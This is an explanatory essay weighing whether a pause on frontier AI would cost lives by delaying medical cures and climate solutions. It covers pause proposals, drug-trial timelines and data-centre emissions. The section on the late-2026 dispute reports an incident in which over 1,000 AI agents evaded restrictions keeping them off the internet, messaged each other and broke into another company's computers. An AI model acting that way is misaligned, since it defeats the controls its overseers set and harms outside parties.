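# Would pausing frontier AI cost lives by delaying solutions to climate change and disease?

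## The claim that slowing AI costs lives, and what a pause would stop

A pause on frontier AI would halt the training of general AI systems above a set size or capability, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, currently the newest from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people who want a pause fear an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose its future prospects. One reply from opponents is that a pause has an opportunity cost, the benefit given up by choosing one course over another. They argue that if AI is going to bring cures for disease or help cut carbon emissions, a pause would delay these benefits, and some people would die in the meantime who could have lived.

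Marc Andreessen gave the best-known and most extreme version of this reply in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the next sentence he called deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, so he has a financial interest in the answer, though that does not make him wrong.

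But he offers little evidence. He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death", among them car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He does not estimate how many lives AI would save, or by when, or what kind of AI would do it. The kind matters because software that brakes a car is narrow AI, built for one kind of task, and the main pause proposals would not stop it. A rejoinder in Fortune (2023), published the day after the manifesto, made this point by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. It also asked about the lives that AI might end.

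### The argument in premises

To get from "AI can save lives" to "a pause would do more harm than good", an opponent of a pause needs four premises:

1. Frontier AI will prevent many deaths.
2. A pause would delay this, because narrow AI and the models that already exist cannot do the same work.
3. The delay would reach patients and emissions nearly in full, so that a year lost in training models means about a year lost in hospitals and power stations.
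4. The deaths from delay outweigh whatever risk the pause removes.

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see how these fit together. Suppose that frontier AI, once mature, would prevent N deaths a year, and that a fraction f of these are deaths that no other AI could prevent. Suppose also that a fraction g of any delay in training carries through to patients, and that the pause lasts T years. Then, roughly:

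deaths from delay ≈ N × f × g × T

In an invented example, a million people die each year, preventing half of those deaths requires frontier AI, and two fifths of any pause carries through as a delay in preventing them. A six-month pause would then lead to about 100,000 deaths, and a ten-year pause to about two million. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them shrinks the toll. The expected benefit to weigh against that toll is the amount by which the pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the number of lives the catastrophe would take.

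On this reading, Andreessen's sentence about "any deceleration" is hard to dispute but doesn't settle much. If frontier AI can do anything for health that nothing else can, and a pause delays any of that benefit, then somebody dies because of the delay. But the same is true of nearly every safety rule that slows down a useful product. Policy depends on how many people would die because of the delay and what the delay would achieve.

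Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a pause would be a terrible mistake. Calling it murder requires a fifth premise, that failing to create a benefit is equivalent to killing. Suppose a regulator holds back a new vaccine for six months to check its side effects, and a thousand people die of the disease in the meantime. She may have judged badly, and any assessment of her decision should include those deaths. But few people would call her a murderer, since she did not cause the disease, did not intend the deaths and was trying to protect other patients. Andreessen's case against a pause is weaker than the case against the regulator, because the vaccine already exists. He could reply as a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes and so sees no deep difference between killing and failing to save. But a strict consequentialist must give equal weight to the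 deaths that reckless AI development might cause, so we would still have to compare the two death tolls, and calling a pause murder would not help us do that.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose members hold that faster technological progress, especially in AI, is a moral good. Andreessen puts @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonymous account of the movement's co-founder Guillaume Verdon, at the top of his list of "patron saints", and says he believes in accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He holds that societies that stop growing die, and that material abundance would let the human population reach 50 billion or more and spread to other planets. On this view, delay harms humanity as a whole, not only patients, and he lists deceleration among his "enemies", along with de-growth and depopulation. In January 2026 his firm reissued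 the podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), in which the two discuss the essay.

The larger and better the future accelerationists expect, the more human extinction would destroy, while a pause of a few years would delay that future by only a few years. So they can't argue against a pause just by pointing to how good that future would be. They also have to argue that the risk of extinction is very small, or that a pause would do nothing to reduce it.

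In April 2023, Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against an open letter that had called for an AI pause of at least six months a few weeks earlier. In an online discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", they said the fears behind the letter were sensationalist and unrealistic. They argued that companies would not stop unless governments made them, and that such government action would hurt competition and innovation. They also said a six-month pause would slow valuable work while doing little good, because artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) was decades away.

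If, as that last argument holds, six months is too short to make AI much safer, it is also short enough that the delay would cause fairly few deaths. The argument's timetable is out of date too. Dario Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He sees this work firsthand as the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

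Ng later opposed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, arguing that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the underlying technology. LeCun, who has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, has not changed his view. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "deluded". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also blamed the year's incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test software. On his account, these were ordinary engineering failures. If LeCun is right about the danger, a pause removes almost no risk of extinction, and even a modest number of deaths from delay is enough reason to reject it.

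### What a pause would stop

How much harm a pause would do depends first on what it covers, and the two best-known proposals cover less than Andreessen's sentence might suggest. One is the open letter that Ng and LeCun attacked, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which gathered 31,810 signatures. The other comes from PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began protesting in spring 2023 and wants a much longer pause. Of the several versions of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) and PauseAI (2025) set numerical limits. These limits use two measures of size: parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training operations, the steps of arithmetic used to train it.

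| | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | PauseAI, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six months | No fixed end: until developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control |
| Means | A public, verifiable halt by all the main developers; a government moratorium if they do not agree quickly | An international treaty and a new agency to inspect and license |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023 | Training of general systems with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 training operations, or capabilities beyond GPT-4's |
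| What goes on | AI development in general | Narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer |

The Future of Life Institute added in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could go on using any system already on the market, and that the halt would affect only "a very small pool of actors". As a precedent, it cited biologists who stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and went on to make huge progress in biotechnology. If the comparison is right, a pause might even bring some cures sooner by preventing an accident or a public backlash. But the biologists' halt was short and covered particular experiments, so it is a better precedent for the six-month pause the institute proposed than for an open-ended ban.

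The institute went further in a 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

Because the pause has no fixed end, there is no fixed limit to the harm its delays could cause. In both versions of its plan, PauseAI accepts that the problem of aligning AI with human wishes may turn out to be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. Any benefit that depended on them would then be permanently lost. The revised plan (PauseAI, 2026) adds another possible delay by letting a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even after it has proved safe.

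PauseAI concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that pausing too early, while the dangers are still small, could deprive people of some of AI's benefits, and that the risks have to be weighed against the downsides of pausing. It thinks the balance already favours a pause, partly because a treaty would take years to negotiate. It also acknowledges that a pause could become a taboo on all AI, and proposes stating in advance that development can resume once developers can build provably safe AI. That condition is hard to meet for software of this kind, and it does little to shorten the wait.

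The exemption for narrow AI is less clear than it looks. PauseAI explains in the same article that it does not define "narrow" or "general" and relies on the three limits instead, because a narrow model that is powerful enough may develop dangerous general abilities. A cancer-imaging model would therefore be exempt because it is small, but a biology model trained on a vast scale might not be. The proposed agency would also have to approve new training runs above a much lower size limit. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, a thousandth of the main limit, and some protein models are already bigger than that. Requiring a licence would not ban these models, and a competent agency might grant one in days, but a pause aimed at chatbots and agents could accidentally slow medical research this way.

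PauseAI's limits are still set at about the level of GPT-4, which is now an old model. In the 2025 version, PauseAI replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 itself scored about 86%, and developers have long since released models that score higher. PauseAI promises in its *FAQ* that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal", which is still true if one counts every spam filter and image classifier. Taken literally, however, the limits would now forbid anyone to train a replacement for the leading models already in use.

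That mostly reduces the harm a pause would do. Neither version orders companies to withdraw models they have already released, so a pause that began today would leave doctors and engineers with tools far better than GPT-4, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty plan built around the United States and China, would explicitly preserve access to current, safe applications while halting dangerous advances. But two things increase the harm. Developers could not train a corrected successor, even one no more capable than today's models, without a guarantee of safety. And if Amodei is right about the recent acceleration, a year of frontier progress is worth more now than it was in 2023.

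### The dispute in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the idea of slowing AI down moved from open letters into mainstream politics, in large part because of an incident at OpenAI that summer. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, described the incident in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), an appeal published on 3 September. By his account, more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into another company's computers. A week later Abdul El-Sayed, then running for the Senate in Michigan, also backed a pause, as reported in Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026).

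Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The ban matters more than the pause to the argument about lost cures, since it would permanently rule out any that only a superintelligence could discover. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

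On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly backed him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The article also reports an objection from David Sacks, a former Trump official, who dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government and suspected them of trying to capture the regulators. Others in Silicon Valley warned that China would catch up. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

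Amodei still opposes a pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its great benefits. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. He thinks democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which limits the length of the delay and so the harm it could do. Andreessen's condemnation still applies to pacing, because it covers any deceleration.

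Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sanders what a pause would be used for, and argued that a halt could even raise the risk of an AI takeover. Amodei had the same doubt about what a pause would be used for when the 2023 letter proposed one. He writes that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's far more capable models could greatly reduce the risk. He reached that view while believing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

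## Would a pause delay cures for disease?

Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, has made the most careful case that it will transform medicine. He began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

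### The compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that once "powerful AI" exists, biology and medicine will make as much progress in five to ten years as they otherwise would in the next 50 to 100. By powerful AI he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he later repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes many copies of such a model working together as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

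Amodei grants that even geniuses run into limits, and he uses the economic idea of marginal returns to think about them. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei asks about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Much of the work in biology is waiting, because cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years. The data are also noisy, the body is extremely complicated, and clinical trials add bureaucracy.

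Amodei still thinks the returns to intelligence are high. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than luck. Scientists could also have made many of them sooner. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at once, and Amodei guesses that they would come at least ten times as fast. But he is very sceptical that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into a year, because some experiments have to follow others.

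CRISPR is a less encouraging example if we follow it through to patients. Researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. Smarter scientists might have saved much of the 25 years before 2012, but engineering, safety tests and trials took up most of the 11 years that followed.

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting so small an effect takes a huge study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks roughly two months would have been enough. If AI produces drugs that work that well, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish. He is right that large effects can be detected in smaller trials. But the vaccine trials were also fast because the virus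 was infecting so many people that researchers could count enough cases within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to run for years to see who develops it, no matter how intelligent the drug's designer is. Amodei accepts that this is a problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes that AI will build cell and animal models good enough to replace some of the waiting.

His forecast also depends on AI that can act as a "virtual biologist", inventing methods, designing experiments and running them through robots or human assistants. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is to picture a tool for analysing data. If he is right, narrow AI could not do the same work. And because his forecast counts from the arrival of powerful AI, a year's delay in building it would postpone the whole century of progress by a year.

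Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, is at least as hopeful. In 2025 he told the American TV programme *60 Minutes* that AI might end all disease within about a decade. WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) reports that ending all disease is still his aim at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said AGI would arrive in two to three years and that people would feel its benefits first in their health.

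Like Amodei, Hassabis doesn't treat these hopes as a reason to rush. In July, TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quoted him on the "precious window before AGI arrives", and in September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In a November interview, covered in 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), he called self-improving AI frightening and said AI should mainly advance science and medicine. He is wary of early legislation, though, and thinks bad regulation is worse than none.

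### From target to patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals for harmful effects. They then test it in progressively larger groups of people and apply to a regulator for approval (the FDA in America), as Built In's *AI Drug Development, Explained* describes. Phase 1 trials mostly check safety, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

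Developing a new drug can take a decade and cost over $2 billion, and only about 10% of new drugs make it through clinical trials, according to Biocompare's *Accelerating Drug Discovery with Generative AI*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, puts human testing alone at about seven years. AI helps most before human testing begins. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that it could cut discovery time by up to half, TechFeed reports.

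Suppose discovery and laboratory testing take four years and trials take six to eight. If AI halves the first four years, the drug reaches patients after eight to ten years instead of ten to twelve. The two years saved matter a great deal to anyone with the disease, but they are only about a fifth of the total wait.

Suppose a pause postpones the AI that would halve the time the early work takes, and researchers start looking for the drug on the day the pause begins. If the pause lasts a year, they do a quarter of the early work at the old speed and the rest at double speed, which takes another year and a half. They finish six months later than they would have without a pause. However long the pause lasts, it delays this drug by at most two years, because that is all the time the AI could have saved. But if nobody could find the drug without the new AI, researchers can't start until the pause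 is over.

| Length of pause | Delay to a drug that new AI would only speed up | Delay to a drug that only new AI could find |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 4 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 10 years |

Even a short pause would delay drugs that only new AI could find by the full length of the pause, unless drugs are already waiting for laboratories or patients. The trials take seven years with or without a pause, so the pause would add to the total time. There is some sign that drugs are already waiting. A source at XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI to develop drugs, told 刘 (2026), in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, that predicting molecules no longer holds the industry back, and that companies still have to make and test them in laboratories.

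Reducing how often drugs fail in trials may matter more than developing them faster. If AI raised the share of drugs that survive trials from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Newsroom America reports that Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, similarly wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage studies. He says AI is already helping, though gradually.

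AI can also shorten trials a little. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ICON, which runs trials for drug makers, will give Anthropic's model Claude to 40,200 staff. Anthropic says slow enrolment delays up to 80% of trials. Finding patients faster would help, but doctors would still have to wait to see how those patients fared.

### Evidence from patients and laboratories

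The best-known test so far is of rentosertib, which PharmaVoice lists among AI's early successes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. In a phase 2a trial, which the company and its clinical partners reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. At the end, patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

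That is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. Insilico had settled on the molecule by early 2021, and even this fast programme then took about four more years to publish one small trial of whether the molecule works.

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1 trials had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results would make sense if AI were good at designing safe molecules and no better than people at predicting which ones will treat a disease. Most of the hoped-for gain depends on the second skill. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped one of its leading candidates in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded with longer treatment.

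Isomorphic has also fallen behind schedule. Hassabis hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of 2025, and the company later aimed for the end of 2026. Newsroom America reports that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November but had not begun any human trials by early December. It also cites MIT Technology Review's judgment that the tech industry has never created a successful drug company.

These companies built specialised systems. General models have a shorter record in medicine, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) described work with six partners. The figures here come from 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies, used Claude to produce about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month with little human help.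 In early laboratory screening, 20 could strip IgE, the antibody behind many allergic reactions, off immune cells, and three of those outperformed the standard drug. At Generate Biomedicines, six scientists used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions for CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cancer. With one design, the cells made about ten times as many receptors and killed tumour cells more efficiently.

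Some of the largest time savings were in paperwork. Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents for the drug company Enveda, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, and flagged seven that they had missed. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that normally takes about three months.

Perhaps the most striking case is Mithril Medicine, whose founder and only employee, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to manage contracts, shipping and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to promising first results in mice. Anthropic then bought the company, making the treatment one of its first drug programmes, and says human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest. If testing took the usual seven years, patients would get the treatment in about 2035, near the end of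 the period in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to cure most major diseases. Trials for rare diseases can be shorter.

As 刘 points out, these results don't show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in patients, since a molecule can bind tightly to its target and still do nothing for the disease. Anthropic also had a reason to present the results favorably. It published them the day after it filed to go public, and its filing listed the potential to discover cures first among AI's benefits, as Ellis-Taitt (2026) notes in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*. The savings in skilled work still look real.

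### Which kind of AI would do the work?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. It can't plan an experiment or hold a conversation, and Amodei calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". The Future of Life Institute calls such software tool AI, meaning AI that does useful work under human control without general autonomous intelligence, and argues that it can deliver cures without anyone building AGI. PauseAI's plan would exempt most of these tools as narrow AI.

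Tools like these are still improving, so a pause on frontier AI would not halt progress in medical AI. 澎湃新闻 reports that Isomorphic says its new design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems of fitting a drug to a protein.

But specialised systems have a weakness that general models were meant to fix. Liu Wei, who invested in some of the first AI drug companies before co-founding one, explains in 中国新闻周刊's *英伟达、字节、谷歌，涌入“救命”的生意* (2026) that the early models usually handled a single task, and someone had to prepare data and retrain the algorithm for each new one. A general model can read the literature, write the analysis code and chase a late shipment. Much of Claude's work for Mithril was of this kind, and no version of AlphaFold could have done it.

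Opponents of a pause are right that narrow AI cannot replace general models. But this doesn't establish their second premise, because a pause on training would leave scientists with both narrow AI and today's general models. Patients would lose whatever the next general models could add. Amodei's argument implies that this loss would be large, because he expects most of the acceleration to come from AI that can direct a whole research programme. The loss would be much smaller if laboratories, data and trials are what hold medicine back.

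Opponents can also argue that a pause would cut investment in narrow AI as well. Frontier companies now pay for a growing amount of medical work. Anthropic has bought two drug startups and set up its own biology laboratory, and OpenAI has bought Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help coordinate drug programmes. Nine of the ten largest drug companies are Anthropic customers, according to 刘. A pause that wiped out much of the frontier companies' value could end some of this work. But investors who could no longer fund larger general models might put more into companies like Isomorphic. A pause could shrink total spending on AI while increasing medicine's share, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

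Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, wants to redirect AI from improving itself to curing cancer, without a slowdown. But giving up self-improvement might slow the frontier too. Amodei thinks self-improvement is the main reason AI has been advancing so fast.

### A patient who would rather wait

Accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress could have saved. Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, examines the idea in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and he grants that if AI can cure it, anyone who slows AI down is in effect letting people die, but he questions whether AI can.

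Emma Pierson, an AI professor, could die of cancer if a pause delays cures, yet she finds herself hoping for delays in AI. In her June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She is 35, her mother developed breast cancer at 45, and surgeons had removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before the essay. Amodei, who was once her mentor, suggested in his 2024 essay that AI could cut deaths from cancer by 95%.

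One reason is that she doesn't expect a cure soon. AI does best in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, she argues, where it can practise endlessly and see at once whether it was right. Data on cancer are finite and come from slow experiments, and researchers aren't allowed to experiment freely on patients. Amodei could reply that a virtual biologist would produce new data by running its own experiments, but those would still be limited by how fast cells grow and patients respond. Pierson adds that scientists and doctors aren't yet making full use of the AI they already have, including AlphaFold and programs that match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis.

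Her other reason is that a more powerful AI would do much more than treat cancer. She would support it if a cure were the only result, but she thinks institutions are not ready for its other effects. Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use it to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down. Anthropic has reportedly since started a scheme that gives trusted institutions its strongest models with looser limits for biology. The episode suggests that time spent on safety doesn't always delay treatments, because researchers can't use a model that its maker considers too dangerous to release.

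Hassabis believes curing serious diseases is the best way to win people over to AI, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. The biologist Ruxandra Teslo disagrees in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* (2026). She argues that people mostly fear losing their purpose and control over their own lives, and that a cancer cure would not be worth losing these permanently. She leaves open whether society faces such a choice.

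By the standard of Andreessen's manifesto, the delay Pierson hopes for would cause deaths, possibly including her own. She can accept that risk for herself, but accepting it for others is harder. Someone whose cancer has already spread may have a year or two left, and might reasonably choose differently. By the worked example's rough estimate, a drug that researchers started work on today with AI's help would reach patients in eight to ten years, when Pierson will be 43 to 45. A one-year pause would add between six months and a year to her wait.

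## Would a pause delay solutions to climate change?

Slowing climate change depends mostly on governments and companies building things that engineers already understand, such as wind farms, power lines and heat pumps, whereas a cancer patient may need a drug that nobody has discovered. On climate, opponents of a pause therefore have more trouble defending their second premise, that narrow AI and existing models cannot do the work. Their strongest argument concerns the clean technologies that are still missing or too expensive.

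### The hopeful case

In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" and founding a space colony would eventually become commonplace. A month later, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was discussing AI's growing demand for electricity. He thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (quoted in Project Syndicate). Bill Gates's climate memo, published in October 2025 shortly before the UN's COP30 summit, names AI among the key technologies for climate solutions, as Dotson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*.

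When Altman, Schmidt and Gates said AI would help with climate change, they weren't arguing against a pause on frontier AI. In his essay, Altman calls for more chips and energy so that AI doesn't become a scarce resource for the rich, but he doesn't explain how AI would fix the climate. Schmidt came closest to arguing against a pause, but he was talking about limits on electricity. He opposed the six-month pause proposed in 2023 because he thought it would benefit China. Gates also opposed it, because he doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Altman has since backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

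Schmidt's bet is also risky because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so a solution that arrives late does not undo the warming caused by emissions in the meantime. Dotson, who models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compares two paths for US emissions that both end at zero. If the country puts off serious cuts until some later breakthrough, it emits more than four times as much along the way. The scenarios are deliberately simple, and he aims them at governments tempted to wait for AI. But an opponent of a pause could use the same reasoning to argue that, if frontier AI would speed up the cuts, delaying it also adds carbon that stays in the air.

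### Technology and politics

Dotson doubts that frontier AI would speed up solutions to climate change much. He thinks the world already has the technology it needs, but fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will are holding it back. More analysis won't help, he argues, because there are already plenty of white papers. The Project Syndicate article similarly argues that even if AGI delivered nuclear fusion, people would still fight over who pays for the energy transition and who loses from it.

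He is largely right about electricity. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, renewable generation should grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year to 2030. By then renewables and nuclear power should supply about half the world's electricity, although coal will probably still be the largest single source.

"We already have the technology" is less true of steel, cement and long-distance flight. In 2023 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that about 35% of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero in 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. Gates calls the extra cost of a clean product over a dirty one the "green premium", and his memo makes reducing that premium to zero a priority. Doing so could make climate policy easier to pass, because a government that would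 lose an election by making cement more expensive might have no trouble requiring clean cement that costs the same.

Solar panels, for example, became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and Texas now has more solar power than almost any other state, even though its leaders have little enthusiasm for climate policy. A rise in fossil fuel prices can also push countries towards clean energy, because they may want to import less oil even if they don't care more about the climate. Evans (2026), in *‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, reports on the IEA's latest outlook, which followed the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

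If frontier AI made clean cement or long-lasting batteries cheap, it would also reduce the political obstacles to cutting emissions, so those obstacles don't prove that AI cannot help.

Solar panels, however, became cheap because German subsidies created a market, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and manufacturers cut costs as they gained experience, not because of a single discovery. A better material from an AI laboratory would still need pilot plants, financing and years of construction, much as a new drug needs trials. That weakens the third premise, that delaying model training by a year would delay new power stations by about a year.

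### What AI's electricity does to the climate

PauseAI's *Environmental impact of AI* criticises AI for the damage it does now, including through data centres that emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide". It does not argue that the world can solve climate change without AI.

That is far too high as an annual figure. The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) put the emissions from all data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. That total includes uses other than AI, such as video streaming and banking. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated emissions from AI alone at between 33 and 80 million tonnes in 2025. PauseAI gives no period. If the IEA's projections hold, data centres as a whole will emit more than two billion tonnes over the next decade, but readers are unlikely to take the phrase to mean ten years of emissions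 from all data centres.

PauseAI's other figures are more accurate. It says that training one model can use more electricity than 100 American homes do in a year, which was about right for GPT-3 in 2020 and is surely too low for today's largest models. It also says that AI may use as much energy as a nation by 2027. The IEA attributed roughly 15% of data-centre demand in 2024 to AI, or about 60 TWh, which is already more electricity than Portugal uses.

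Data centres' demand for electricity is growing quickly. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) put their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's November outlook raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and that coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Applying the 70% rise to the earlier figure of 180 million tonnes gives emissions of about 300 million tonnes in 2030.

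Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that these projections come from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, and they could be badly wrong. The energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text query. Shortages of chips and grid connections also limit how fast companies can build data centres. Still, renewable generation should grow each year by about as much as all data centres will use in 2030. Data centres are a serious problem for some local grids but account for a small part of global warming.

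### What AI could save

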